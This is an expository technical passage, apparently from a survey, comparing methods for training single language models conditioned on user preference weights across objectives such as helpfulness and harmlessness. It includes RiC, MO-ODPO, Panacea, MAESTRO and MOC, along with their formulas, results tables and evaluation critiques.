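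Real models are limited, and the crudest does not use $\mathbf{w}$ at all. Its average score is $\boldsymbol{\mu}^\top\mathbf{J}$, where $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ is the average preference vector under $p$, so training produces the best policy for those average weights. If $p$ is symmetric, the average weights are equal, and every user gets the equal-weights compromise.

A model that does respond to $\mathbf{w}$ can still do badly for some users. Lee and colleagues prove this with a simple construction. Suppose 10% of the sampled vectors fall in a hard region, and that the available parameter settings force a choice between two models. One scores 1.0 on the easy vectors and 0.3 on the hard ones. The other scores 0.8 and 0.5. The averages are

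$$0.9\times1.0+0.1\times0.3=0.93\qquad\text{and}\qquad0.9\times0.8+0.1\times0.5=0.77,$$

so training on the average picks the first model and leaves users in the hard region with 0.3. The construction shows that this can happen, not how often it does. But it does mean that $p$, which is irrelevant for a perfect model, decides which users a limited model serves well.

### Writing target scores into the prompt

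Rewards-in-Context (RiC), the method of Yang and colleagues, conditions on something other than weights. It starts from a dataset of prompts and responses. Reward models score every response, and the scores, rounded to one decimal place, go into the prompt with a text marker for each objective. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning then teaches the model to reproduce the response from the extended prompt, with the loss

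$$-\sum_i\log\pi_\theta\big(y_i\mid x,\,r_1(x,y),\dots,r_K(x,y),\,y_{<i}\big).$$

Bad responses are useful here too, because they show the model what a low score looks like. After training, the user's desired scores replace the measured ones.

With unlimited data and capacity, the model that minimises this loss would answer a prompt $x$ and target $\mathbf{R}$ with

$$\pi(y\mid x,\mathbf{R})\;\propto\;\begin{cases}\pi_{\mathrm{data}}(y\mid x)&\text{if }\mathbf{r}(x,y)=\mathbf{R},\\0&\text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

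where $\pi_{\mathrm{data}}$ is the distribution of responses in the dataset. In other words, it imitates the responses that got those scores. Nothing in the loss pushes scores upwards, and the loss doesn't determine what happens for a target that no response in the data meets. Unfortunately those are the targets people want. In HH-RLHF, the scores cluster in the middle, and few responses lie near the front.

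An online stage is supposed to fill this gap. RiC samples prompts from the training set and gives each one a target near the front by setting every reward but one to its maximum and drawing the remaining one at random from its range. The model generates responses to these targets, and the reward models score them. RiC keeps only responses with at least one score above its threshold, which Yang and colleagues set at the 70th percentile of each reward. These responses and the original examples that pass the same filter become data for another round of supervised fine-tuning.

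This filter is loose. If two rewards were independent, 51% of responses with the original score distribution would pass. A very helpful response passes however harmful it is, which is deliberate because such a response may well be on the Pareto front. The model improves by generating responses and learning to imitate the selected ones, so progress depends on it sometimes producing responses better than those it learned from.

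Users still state weights, so RiC needs a map from weights to target scores. The obvious choice is linear, where a weight of 0.3 becomes a target 30% of the way up the reward's range. But then a user with equal weights on two objectives asks for a middling score on both. Yang and colleagues instead derive the targets from an idealised problem: maximise the weighted sum of normalised scores when those scores must lie inside a region with an assumed shape. If the region is a quarter-disc, the targets are proportional to $w_k/\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert_2$. The version they used in their main experiments comes from a square region, which by itself would set every target to its maximum, so they adjusted it by hand:

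$$R_k=\begin{cases}r_k^{\max}&\text{if }w_k\ge 1/K,\\[2pt] r_k^{\min}+K\,w_k\,(r_k^{\max}-r_k^{\min})&\text{if }w_k<1/K.\end{cases}$$

For two rewards that each range from −2 to 2, the three maps give these targets:

| Weights | Linear | Quarter-disc | Adjusted square |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0) | (0.83, 0.83) | (2, 2) |
| (0.8, 0.2) | (1.2, −1.2) | (1.88, −1.03) | (2, −0.4) |

Both non-linear maps gave better fronts than the linear one and performed about equally well. But the maps use only the range of each reward, not the shape of the actual front. At equal weights, the adjusted map sets both requested rewards to their maximum, which may be impossible to achieve. The model then produces whatever it has learned to associate with such a request.

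### Target scores are not weights

A target score specifies a result, while a weight specifies how to choose between results. If a user asks how long to boil an egg, the objectives don't conflict. A full answer is both helpful and harmless, so a model that maximises the weighted sum should give one even to a user who puts only 0.2 on helpfulness. RiC's map turns the same user's weights into a helpfulness target 40% of the way up the range, which the model learns to meet with a mediocre answer. Targets can also be impossible to meet. If someone asks how to steal a car, there may be no response that gets the maximum score on both objectives, but any set of weights still picks out a best available response.

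Targets have the advantage of letting users directly specify points on the front that weights skip or can't select. But Yang and colleagues warn that malicious users could set harmful target rewards, a problem they attribute to all conditional training. With non-negative weights, users can't request harm for its own sake, although a zero weight on harmlessness removes any incentive to avoid it.

SteerLM (2023) also conditions supervised fine-tuning on attribute scores, but it uses a small set of discrete levels and, according to Yang and colleagues, doesn't aim for the Pareto front. Controllable Preference Optimization (2024) combines target levels with DPO-style training. It needs scores or labels for every objective on every response, but preference data for different objectives usually come from separate datasets.

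### Writing weights into the prompt

Weights can go into the prompt as easily as scores can, but the data then contain no ready-made examples of what each weight should produce. *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO* (Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) presents multi-objective online DPO (MO-ODPO), which gets these examples from the model itself.

For each training prompt $x$, MO-ODPO draws weights from $p$, rounds them to one decimal place, and puts a short instruction in front of the prompt that lists each objective's name and weight. Call the result $x'$. The current model generates two responses to $x'$. The reward models score both, but they receive only the original prompt, so the scores don't depend on the weights. The response with the higher weighted sum becomes the chosen one, $y^+$, and the other becomes the rejected one, $y^-$. One update then follows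 on the usual DPO loss:

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x')}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+\mid x')}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x')}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-\mid x')}\right).$$

Suppose the two responses have the same reward vectors as policies A and B, (0.8, 0.3) and (0.5, 0.6). The first wins if the prompt gives weights (0.7, 0.3), and the second wins if it gives (0.3, 0.7). The update therefore pushes the model in opposite directions depending on the weights, which is how it learns to follow them. If one response is better on both objectives, it wins under any weights, so the model can learn from that pair to write better responses but not to follow the weights. Most HH-RLHF pairs are probably useful for learning to follow the weights, since the helpfulness and harmlessness scorers usually rank the two responses differently.

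The label records which response won but not by how much. If the rewards have different spreads, the reward that varies most therefore determines most labels, so Gupta and colleagues rescale every reward to roughly 0 to 1. MO-ODPO also only approximates the objective at the start of this section, because the closed-form optimum for fixed weights depends on the size of the reward differences, which the labels omit. DPO would recover that optimum if the labels were drawn at random from the Bradley–Terry model, so that the lower-scoring response sometimes won when the scores were close.

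*One Model for All* (2026) introduces Multi-Objective Control, which also trains a single preference-conditioned policy but applies multi-objective optimisation at the policy level. Multi-objective optimisation methods look for updates that improve several objectives together, whereas a plain weighted sum can rise even when one objective gets worse. As in MO-ODPO, the user supplies the preference vector through the prompt, so the two methods differ in how they train the policy.

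### Putting weights into the parameters

A model might learn to ignore preference weights stated in a few words at the start of a long prompt. One reason to build the weights into the model's parameters instead is that they are harder to ignore there.

Conditional Language Policy (CLP), from 2024, keeps a separate copy of some parameters for each objective and combines the copies according to the preference vector. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as injecting the weights into the attention layers, the parts of the network that relate tokens to each other. The objectives can share the remaining parameters. CLP resembles Rewarded Soups but trains the combination. Each training step draws a preference vector, merges the copies, and updates them on the reward weighted by that vector. If $\theta_k$ is the copy for objective $k$ and the merge is $\sum_k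 w_k\theta_k$, the chain rule makes the gradient for $\theta_k$ equal to $w_k$ times the gradient for the merged parameters. Each copy therefore changes most when its objective has a high weight, but it also learns from intermediate trade-offs, which the experts in Rewarded Soups are not trained on.

Panacea needs far fewer separate parameters. It builds on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weight matrices frozen and learns a small correction to each one. In Panacea's version, the correction is a sum of simple pieces $u v^\top$, each a column vector times a row vector, and each piece has a strength called a singular value. Zhong and colleagues use eight pieces with learned strengths that don't depend on the user, and one extra piece per objective whose strength is the user's weight:

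$$W(\mathbf{w})=W_0+\sum_{i=1}^{8}d_i\,u_iv_i^\top+s\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_k\,u_{8+k}v_{8+k}^\top.$$

$W_0$ is the frozen matrix. Training learns the vectors $u$ and $v$, the strengths $d_i$ and the scale $s$ separately for each matrix in the network. The scale is there because the learned strengths typically fell between $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-2}$, so an unscaled weight of 0.5 would be far larger. Fixed scales from 1 down to $10^{-5}$ all gave markedly worse fronts than a learned one.

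At each training step, Panacea draws a preference vector, inserts it into every adapted matrix, and computes one training objective per reward. It combines these objectives by a weighted sum or the Tchebycheff rule, using the preference vector as the weights, and then updates the learned parameters. The objectives can come from RLHF, DPO or supervised fine-tuning.

The formula also shows how close Panacea is to a soup. Because the weights sum to one,

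$$W(\mathbf{w})=\sum_k w_k\,W(\mathbf{e}_k),$$

where $\mathbf{e}_k$ puts all the weight on objective $k$. The parameters for any compromise are thus a weighted average of the parameters for the extremes, just as in Rewarded Soups. What changes is that the extreme models differ only in one simple piece per matrix, and that training covers the compromises directly. But everything a compromise requires still has to come from straight-line interpolation, which makes the assumption behind Panacea's theorem more demanding than it first appears.

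Conditioning through parameters also makes serving harder. Gupta and colleagues point out that when users want different weights, merging parameters for each query takes a lot of computation, even with low-rank corrections. If the weights are in the prompt instead, all users can share the same parameters. The two methods can be combined, and Gupta and colleagues report that CLP steers better when the weights are also in the prompt.

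### Which preferences to train on

The methods that sample weights mostly draw them from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard family of distributions over non-negative numbers that sum to one. Its density is

$$p(\mathbf{w})\;\propto\;\prod_k w_k^{\alpha_k-1}.$$

When all the parameters $\alpha_k$ equal 1, every preference vector is equally likely. Values below 1 make it more likely that one objective has nearly all the weight, and equal values above 1 make vectors near the centre more likely.

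An example shows why the choice matters. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, with reward vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.7, 0.7). The balanced response is best when both weights are between 0.3 and 0.7, and otherwise an extreme response is best. Suppose also that two models each learned only part of this. One always gives the extreme response that better suits the weights, and the other always gives the balanced response. The last two columns show how much weighted reward each model loses on average, compared with always choosing the best response.

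| Dirichlet parameters | Both weights between 0.3 and 0.7 | One weight above 0.9 | Loss, extremes only | Loss, always balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 26% | 41% | 0.026 | 0.144 |
| (1, 1) | 40% | 20% | 0.040 | 0.090 |
| (5, 5) | 80% | 0.2% | 0.089 | 0.012 |

Training under (0.5, 0.5) barely penalizes a model that never learns to compromise, and training under (5, 5) barely penalizes one that gives everyone the same compromise, so neither setting strongly corrects the problem it allows.

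Gupta and colleagues saw both failures in MO-ODPO. On HH-RLHF, low values of $\alpha$ produced a model that could be helpful or harmless but couldn't balance the two, and higher values made it more steerable. On Reddit summaries, high values made the responses cluster around a single point on the front. They used $\alpha=1.0$ for HH-RLHF and $\alpha=0.7$ for Reddit summaries.

Lee and colleagues found a similar reversal within one dataset. They trained their own prompt-conditioned model on HH-RLHF with each of the three distributions in the table. The (5, 5) distribution worked best for harmlessness against helpfulness but worst for humour against helpfulness, where the front collapsed. Lee and colleagues report that CLP's experiments also showed that a prompt-conditioned model is particularly sensitive to the distribution and steers better when it is narrower.

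Developers can tune $\alpha$ for each task, as Gupta and colleagues did, but each value they try requires another training run. The distribution also stays fixed throughout each run, although the region where the model does badly may change as it learns.

### Letting the model's weak spots choose

MAESTRO, the method that Lee and colleagues published in October 2026, changes the distribution during training. Its objective is

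$$\max_\theta\;\min_{\boldsymbol{\alpha}\in\mathcal{A}}\;\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{w}\sim\mathrm{Dir}(\boldsymbol{\alpha})}\big[J_{\mathbf{w}}(\theta)\big].$$

The policy trains on preference vectors sampled from a Dirichlet distribution. An adversary adjusts the distribution's parameters $\boldsymbol{\alpha}$ to make vectors with low weighted scores more likely. The parameters must stay in a set $\mathcal{A}$, which limits each one to between 0.001 and 100.

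An adversary that could choose any distribution would put all its probability on the single worst weight vector. Training would then improve the model at that one vector, and the target would jump whenever another vector became the worst. A Dirichlet distribution with bounded parameters has to spread its probability out, so it tests something slightly milder than the true worst case. If changing the weights by a total of $\delta$ changes the score by at most $L\delta$, then for two objectives the proven gap from the true worst case is about $0.14L$.

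MAESTRO gives the model the user's weights as plain text. A weight of 0.8 on harmlessness and 0.2 on helpfulness becomes the prefix "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful". This is followed by a short description of each objective, an instruction to prioritize those with higher weights, and then the user's prompt. MAESTRO adds no conditioning modules and, unlike RiC, doesn't require knowing the range of each reward. Leaving out the descriptions of the objectives reduced coverage at the extremes.

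The adversary starts from $\boldsymbol{\alpha}=(1,\dots,1)$. Each iteration then goes as follows.

1. Sample eight prompts, draw a preference vector $\mathbf{w}_j$ for each from the current Dirichlet distribution, and generate and score a response to each.
2. Convert each reward into a number between 0 and 1 by comparing it with the other responses in the batch of size $B=8$:
$$\tilde r_{j,k}=\frac{1}{B-1}\sum_{j'\ne j}\sigma\big(r_{j,k}-r_{j',k}\big).$$
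The adversary's score for the response is $R_j=\mathbf{w}_j^\top\tilde{\mathbf{r}}_j$, and $b$ is the average of these scores.
3. Estimate how the average score would change with each Dirichlet parameter:
$$g_k=\frac1B\sum_j(R_j-b)\,\big(\log w_{j,k}-\psi(\alpha_k)+\psi(\textstyle\sum_i\alpha_i)\big).$$
Here $\psi$ is the digamma function, the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function. It enters because $\psi(\alpha_k)-\psi(\sum_i\alpha_i)$ is the average of $\log w_k$ under the current distribution.
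4. Multiply $\alpha_k$ by $\exp(-\eta g_k)$ and clip it to the allowed range. The step size $\eta$ is 0.1 for two objectives and 0.3 for three.
5. Draw new preference vectors from the updated distribution for 64 prompts, generate responses, and update the policy with PPO on the raw weighted reward.

The last bracket in step 3 is positive when objective $k$ had more weight than usual and negative when it had less. At the start of training with two objectives, the average of $\log w_k$ is −1. For a response generated at equal weights, $\log 0.5\approx-0.69$, so the bracket is about +0.31 for both objectives. If that response scored below the batch average, both entries of $g$ fall, both parameters grow, and the distribution shifts towards equal weights. For a response generated at (0.9, 0.1), the brackets are about +0.89 and −1.30. A below-average score then raises $\alpha_1$ and lowers $\alpha_2$,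 so later vectors put more weight on the first objective.

Reward models have arbitrary zero points, so without the conversion in step 2, adding a constant to one reward would move the lowest weighted score to a different part of the simplex. The conversion uses only differences within the batch, so the constant cancels. But each of the eight responses answers a different prompt, and a reward model's zero point can vary by prompt, which makes the signal noisy. The converted scores also aren't the quantity in the minimax objective. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the adversary's update is a heuristic, not an unbiased gradient of that objective, so their theory motivates the algorithm without proving that it works.

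They do prove that if a single setting of the parameters is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible score at every preference vector, it is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best value of the minimax objective. The converse is false, because a model can have the best attainable worst case and still do worse than it could for users whose scores are well above that worst case.

The KL penalty can also hold a single conditioned model back more than an expert trained on one objective. The expert trains on its reward at full weight, whereas a model that ignored its preference input would train on each of $K$ rewards at an average weight of $1/K$ if the preference distribution is symmetric. The same $\beta$ would therefore hold that model back $K$ times as strongly. Real conditioned models fall somewhere between these cases. Lee and colleagues saw some improvement when they divided $\beta$ by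 the number of objectives, as would be expected if the model responds only partly to its input. However, the improvement may have come from the greater total divergence from the reference model that those runs allowed.

The Dirichlet family can't represent every pattern of weakness. With two objectives, a Dirichlet distribution can have one peak in the interior or concentrate at the ends, but it can't concentrate around two separate compromises, such as (0.3, 0.7) and (0.7, 0.3), with little probability between them.

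A deeper problem is that a low score doesn't show that the model is undertrained. The best attainable weighted score $V^*(\mathbf{w})$ is a maximum of linear functions of $\mathbf{w}$, so it is convex and often lowest somewhere in the middle. Policies A and B, for example, score (0.8, 0.3) and (0.5, 0.6), so the best available score is 0.8 at weights (1, 0), 0.6 at (0, 1), and only 0.55 at equal weights. An adversary that looks for low scores would therefore choose weights near the centre even if the model could not be improved there. Lee and colleagues found that scores were far higher at the two extremes than near the centre, and took this to mean that the adversary concentrates on genuine conflicts. It probably does, but training on a conflict isn't useful if the model already resolves it as well as possible.

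The shortfall $V^*(\mathbf{w})-J_{\mathbf{w}}(\theta)$ would be a better guide, since it is zero wherever the model can't improve. But measuring it requires the best score at each preference vector, and the direct way to find that score is to train a separate model for each vector, which conditioned models are meant to avoid.

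## How well do conditioned models cover the trade-offs, and why do they miss some?

In the published comparisons, a single conditioned model usually produces a better Pareto front than merged experts, with similar or less training compute. It does best when users want a compromise between objectives, but a specialist model often scores higher for users who care about only one. Each of the three main comparisons comes from the developers of the winning method, who also chose the settings for the competing methods, so the evidence needs some caution. When other groups re-ran two of the newer methods, MO-ODPO and PAMA (He and Maghsudi), the results were worse.

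### MAESTRO against merged and separate models

Lee and colleagues compared MAESTRO with five other methods on Llama 2 7B. They evaluated each method at eleven preference vectors, from (0, 1) to (1, 0) in steps of 0.1. The table shows their averages over five training runs for the trade-off between harmlessness and helpfulness on BeaverTails. The best-served column isn't in their paper, but it follows from the worst-served score and the gap between the two, which they report.

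| Method | Hypervolume | Average weighted score | Score at the worst-served preference | Score at the best-served preference | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded Soups | 8.79 | 0.98 | 0.29 | 2.33 | 18.53 |
| Bone Soups | 9.48 | 1.12 | 0.41 | 2.41 | at least 18.78 |
| RiC | 6.60 | 0.83 | 0.02 | 2.19 | 20.12 |
| Panacea | 7.72 | 0.77 | 0.32 | 1.56 | 20.37 |
| MAESTRO | 10.59 | 1.32 | 0.76 | 1.92 | 8.95 |

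MAESTRO has the largest hypervolume and the highest average, and its score at the worst-served preference is nearly twice the best rival's. But three of the four rivals beat it at the best-served preference. The same three also beat it there when humour is traded off against helpfulness, with Bone Soups scoring about 2.49 and MAESTRO about 2.19. The best-served preferences are probably the extremes, since weighted scores on BeaverTails were far higher there than near the centre. Some loss at the extremes is unsurprising, because a conditioned model's single training run has to cover all the trade-offs, while an expert's covers only one objective.

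The table has no row for multi-objective RLHF, which trains a separate model for each preference vector. Lee and colleagues say that MAESTRO matches or exceeds it, but they show this only in plots of the Pareto fronts. This is unfortunate because the comparison bears most directly on whether one set of parameters can serve everyone.

The compute figures are easier to interpret. The separate models took about 9.3 GPU hours each, so MAESTRO uses about as much compute as one ordinary run. The adversary adds little because it needs only eight extra responses for every 64 the policy trains on.

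To test whether the adversary matters, Lee and colleagues replaced it with three fixed Dirichlet distributions on HH-RLHF. For harmlessness against helpfulness, the best fixed distribution covered the same range as MAESTRO, with a slightly worse trade-off at each point. For humour against helpfulness, none of the three covered the hard region, and MAESTRO's lead was much larger. A developer with only the first pair of objectives could probably do without an adversary. But the best fixed distribution differs between the pairs, and nobody would know before training which one to use.

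The evidence for three objectives is limited. Lee and colleagues evaluated only 13 preference vectors. They report, based on a plot, that MAESTRO covered a wider region than the soups and RiC, but they give no hypervolume for this comparison.

MAESTRO's advantage disappears when the objectives hardly conflict. On Reddit summaries, its hypervolume was 1.478, compared with 1.470 for Bone Soups, a difference far smaller than the variation between training runs. With a different scorer for summary quality, MAESTRO gave nearly identical responses at every preference vector. Even the separately trained models covered only a narrow range of trade-offs with that scorer, so the rewards themselves conflicted little.

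Some details of the set-up favour MAESTRO. Lee and colleagues ran Bone Soups without its final step, which moves the merged model further from its starting point, because the released code tunes that step on data that overlap with the training set. They also had to write their own version of Panacea. But MAESTRO outperformed Bone Soups at all three learning rates they tried, and it outperformed every method when they re-scored the responses with reward models not used in training. RiC's front collapsed under those scorers, which suggests that RiC had learned the quirks of its reward models.

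Writing the weights into the prompt also allows some transfer. Lee and colleagues gave a policy trained on one pair of objectives the prefix for the other pair, and it covered four to five times the range that the untrained base model covered with the same prompts. So the policy had learned something general about following stated weights, although the test was easier because both pairs include helpfulness.

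### MO-ODPO and Multi-Objective Control

Gupta and colleagues tested MO-ODPO on HH-RLHF and Reddit summaries with two sizes of PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023. To keep compute roughly equal, they trained MO-ODPO for two epochs (passes through the data) and each of the two Rewarded Soups experts for one. MO-ODPO's front dominated those of Rewarded Soups, RiC and a prompt-conditioned model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning.

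MO-ODPO didn't dominate a soup of experts trained with online DPO. The soup reached the highest score on each individual objective, but MO-ODPO had better trade-offs in between because each expert did poorly on the objective it hadn't trained for. MAESTRO's results show the same pattern. Two teams found it with different base models and training algorithms, so it is more credible than either team's ranking of methods.

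A policy can learn to exploit the reward models used in training, which inflates its scores, so Gupta and colleagues also used Gemini 1.0 Ultra to compare 1,000 responses at weights of (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8). A method won a comparison only if its response was better on one objective and at least tied on the other, and if the result stayed the same when the order of the responses was swapped. MO-ODPO's win rates were 3–15% higher than the other methods'. Its win rate was lowest against the other prompt-conditioned model, so much of the benefit may come from training one model on many weights, regardless of the algorithm.

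When Lee and colleagues tried MO-ODPO on Llama 2 7B, the front collapsed. They searched over the learning rate, the Dirichlet parameter and $\beta$, and trained for up to four epochs, which improved the scores slightly but did not spread them out. In Gupta and colleagues' original experiments, the spread was also small after one epoch, but it grew considerably with more training. Lee and colleagues' front probably collapsed because their base model produced too few pairs of responses whose winner depended on the objective weights. They also trained only low-rank corrections, whereas Gupta and colleagues updated all of their model's parameters, so Lee and colleagues treat the collapse as a property of their own set-up.

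Multi-Objective Control (MOC), the method in *One Model for All*, had the largest reported lead over separately trained models. The experiments used Llama models on HH-RLHF prompts.

| Method | Hypervolume, humour and helpfulness | Hypervolume, harmlessness and helpfulness | Kendall's tau for the two pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOC | 14.176 | 10.220 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| RiC | 6.692 | 9.257 | 0.78, 0.91 |
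| Multi-objective RLHF | 6.769 | 9.047 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Rewarded Soups | 6.100 | 8.905 | 1.00, 0.96 |

The hypervolume comparison is unfair to multi-objective RLHF, which had five weight settings where the other methods had eleven. More points on the same front give a larger hypervolume. Suppose the true front is the straight line from (0, 1) to (1, 0), the reference point is the origin, and each weight setting produces the matching point on the line. The eleven settings then have a hypervolume of 0.45, and the five have 0.37, which is 18% lower. An effect of that size could explain MOC's 13% lead on harmlessness and helpfulness, but not its lead on humour and helpfulness, where its hypervolume was more than double that of multi-objective RLHF.

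The ranking of the baselines also differs between papers. RiC has a larger hypervolume than Rewarded Soups in this table but a smaller one in Lee and colleagues' experiments on BeaverTails. The papers differ in both datasets and tuning, and a new method's lead over an old one probably depends on both.

### A good front does not make a model steerable

The last column of the table measures steerability with Kendall's tau, which compares the order of the results with the order of the weights and equals 1 when they match completely. By this measure MOC ties with multi-objective RLHF. But tau doesn't measure how much the results change. A model whose helpfulness rose only from 0.50 to 0.51 as the weight on it went from 0 to 1 would also score 1, as long as its helpfulness never fell along the way.

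MOC's training also targets something close to this measure. Alongside the weighted reward, it penalises the distance between the average reward vector and the preference vector once that distance exceeds a threshold. This treats the weights partly as target scores, so the penalty can push a reward down when it is above its target. *One Model for All* defends this by arguing that control means giving users what they asked for, and that higher rewards aren't always better. But a user who set the weights to show how much each reward matters might not want a reward lowered for exceeding a target.

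A method can also have a poor Pareto front but a good average score. On Reddit summaries, Panacea had the lowest hypervolume of the five methods, 0.790, but the highest average weighted score, 0.670. Its scores were very uneven, at about 2.52 for the best-served preference and −0.62 for the worst, compared with 1.87 and −0.28 for MAESTRO. High scores for users near Panacea's best-served preference therefore raised its average. A small gap between the best and worst scores isn't enough to show good coverage either, because a model that ignores the weights may also have one.

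These measures all leave out changes that no reward model scores. Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2026), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, measured such side effects in a text-rewriting task. They scored each text on reading difficulty, formality, lexical diversity and length, using fixed formulas rather than learned scorers, and rescaled every score to run from 0 to 1. If the original text is at $z_0$, the user wants $z^*$ and the model's rewrite is at $\hat z$, the steering error is the distance $\lVert z^*-\hat z\rVert$. They split this error into a part along the requested direction and a part at right angles to it:

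$$\text{miscalibration}=\frac{\lVert\text{error along }z^*-z_0\rVert}{\lVert z^*-z_0\rVert},\qquad \text{side effects}=\frac{\lVert\text{error at right angles to }z^*-z_0\rVert}{\lVert\hat z-z_0\rVert}.$$

Suppose a user wants to raise reading difficulty from 0.3 to 0.7 and leave formality at 0.5, but the model raises difficulty to 0.6 and formality to 0.8. The steering error is $\sqrt{0.1^2+0.3^2}\approx0.32$. Miscalibration is $0.1/0.4=0.25$, because the model made only three quarters of the requested increase in difficulty. The side-effect score is $0.3/\sqrt{0.3^2+0.3^2}\approx0.71$, because the text moved as far in formality as in difficulty.

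The main test had 2,048 requests, each asking for changes on three of the four scales, and covered models released up to 2025. Llama 3.3 70B had a median steering error of 0.452, compared with 0.770 for picking levels at random. Miscalibration fell with model size, from 0.667 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.455 for the 70B version, but side effects hardly improved. The best median for side effects in the Llama family was 0.718, so a typical rewrite moved about as far in directions that weren't requested as in the one that was.

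Conditioned models miss some trade-offs partly because they tend to change certain attributes together. When Chang and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 70B for harder text without mentioning formality, the text also became more formal. Steering error was 0.404 for requests that matched this tendency, such as harder and more formal text, and 0.535 for requests that went against it, such as harder and less formal text.

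More detailed prompts reduced the 8B model's miscalibration to as little as 0.444, but its side effects remained severe. Best-of-N sampling, which generates $N$ rewrites and keeps the one with the lowest steering error, worked better. With four samples, the 8B model's error fell to 0.404, lower than any tested model achieved in a single attempt. The small model could therefore produce good rewrites, but it rarely did. Beyond four samples, each doubling of $N$ lowered the median error by at most 0.031.

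Chang and colleagues then trained Llama 3.1 8B with reinforcement learning, using steering error as a penalty. This experiment covered only reading difficulty and formality, changing one per request, so its averages aren't comparable with the medians above.

| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Steering error | Miscalibration | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Before training, best of 128 | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
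| Trained against miscalibration only | 0.210 | 0.542 | 0.366 |
| Trained against side effects only | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |
| Trained against the full steering error | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |

Training more than halved the steering error, almost entirely by reducing miscalibration. The trained model's side-effect score was 0.160, slightly worse than the original model's. The paper's text gives a reduced score of 0.121, but its results list that as the score for best-of-128. The original model's score is misleadingly good because, until training eliminated the behavior, the model copied the source text unchanged for 13.2% of requests, which avoids side effects by making no edits.

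The trained model also had nearly equal side effects on requests that followed the usual correlation and requests that went against it. Chang and colleagues take this as a sign that it learned to control the two attributes separately. But the gap closed mainly because side effects rose from 0.216 to 0.322 on requests that followed the correlation, while they fell only slightly, from 0.330 to 0.317, on those that went against it.

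The users in this study ask for levels rather than weights, so the study does not test a model trained on preference vectors. But similar side effects are likely in conditioned models. MAESTRO's prompt describes humour as brief and casual and helpfulness as thorough and detailed, so a user who asks for more humour will probably also get a shorter answer, which the hypervolume would not show.

### Two proposed causes of missing trade-offs

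*Barriers to Pareto Steerability in Preference-Conditioned LLM Alignment* (2026) proposes two reasons why conditioned models fail to cover the front between helpfulness and harmlessness. The first is an "optimization gap", in which conflicting gradients fragment the model's behaviour across preferences. There is also a "geometric gap", because weighted sums can't recover non-convex regions of the front. According to the abstract, fixing only one gap was not enough in the setting studied, and the paper evaluates a method that combines meta-learning (training a model to adapt quickly) with a scalarisation that accounts for the front's shape. The abstract gives no measurements of either gap.

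The optimisation gap is plausible because the model uses the same parameters for all preference vectors. A gradient is the direction in parameter space that raises an objective fastest, and two gradients conflict when they point more than 90 degrees apart. Suppose a model has two parameters, with a gradient of (4, 0) for helpfulness and (−0.8, 0.6) for harmlessness. Their equal-weight average is (1.6, 0.3). The dot product of this step with each gradient gives the rate at which that objective changes. Helpfulness changes at +6.4 and harmlessness at −1.1. If the helpfulness gradient were (1, 0) instead, the angle would be the same, but the average step would improve both objectives at a rate of 0.1. Harmlessness therefore falls in the first case because the gradients both conflict and differ in size.

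The geometric gap is harder to accept, because a front has no dents if the policy can be any distribution over responses. Lee and colleagues call this condition an idealisation for any single network, which is fair because networks have limited capacity.

But a conditioned model can easily get around this limit if the operator picks one of two preference vectors at random for each response. The average scores then fall on the straight line between the two policies. Suppose a non-linear scalarisation finds a new policy between those two. If it lies below the line, choosing at random does better on average. If it lies above, it has a higher weighted sum than either policy at some set of weights, so training on those weights should have found it or something better. Missing it would then be a failure of optimisation rather than a result of geometry.

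The geometric gap remains only when the new policy lies on the line, because no choice of weights singles out a particular compromise on a flat stretch of the front. This seems to happen in a small game in *One Model for All*, where the player can fish or gather wood. Separate agents trained on nine different weighted sums mostly pursued one resource at the expense of the other, while MOC's single agent spread its results along the front.

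A non-linear scalarisation could therefore improve a language model's coverage even if the front is convex, either because the front is nearly flat or because the new objective is easier to train on. The finding that both fixes are needed is as consistent with these explanations as with a non-convex front.

### How raising the total can lower an objective

*Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* explains when an objective gets worse during training even though the combined score improves. Let $s(x,y)$ be the combined score. A small step of KL-regularised training multiplies the probability of each response by $\exp(\eta\,s(x,y))$, where $\eta$ is the step size, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. When $\eta$ is small, each probability changes by a factor of about $1+\eta(s-\bar s)$, where $\bar s$ is the average score for that prompt. The expected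 reward on objective $k$ therefore changes by

$$\Delta J_k\;\approx\;\eta\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{Cov}(r_k,s)\big]\;=\;\eta\sum_j w_j\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{Cov}(r_k,r_j)\big],$$

where the covariance is over the model's own responses to a prompt and the second form applies to a weighted sum. An objective improves if the responses with higher combined scores also tend to do better on that objective.

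For two equally spread rewards with correlation $\rho$, objective $k$ improves only if $w_k+(1-w_k)\rho>0$. Lee and colleagues measured a rank correlation of about −0.65 between harmlessness and helpfulness on HH-RLHF. If this held within each prompt, an objective with a weight below about 0.39 would start to fall. A fall in harmlessness may be the trade-off that a user who gave it a weight of only 0.2 asked for, and it is a training failure only if an available policy would have served that user better.

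Interference can also occur where there is no real conflict. Suppose a model gives three kinds of answer to a maths problem.

| Answer | Accurate | Concise | Clear | Score at equal weights | Initial probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right but long and muddled | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 49% |
| Wrong but short and clear | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2/3 | 49% |
| Right, short and clear | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2% |

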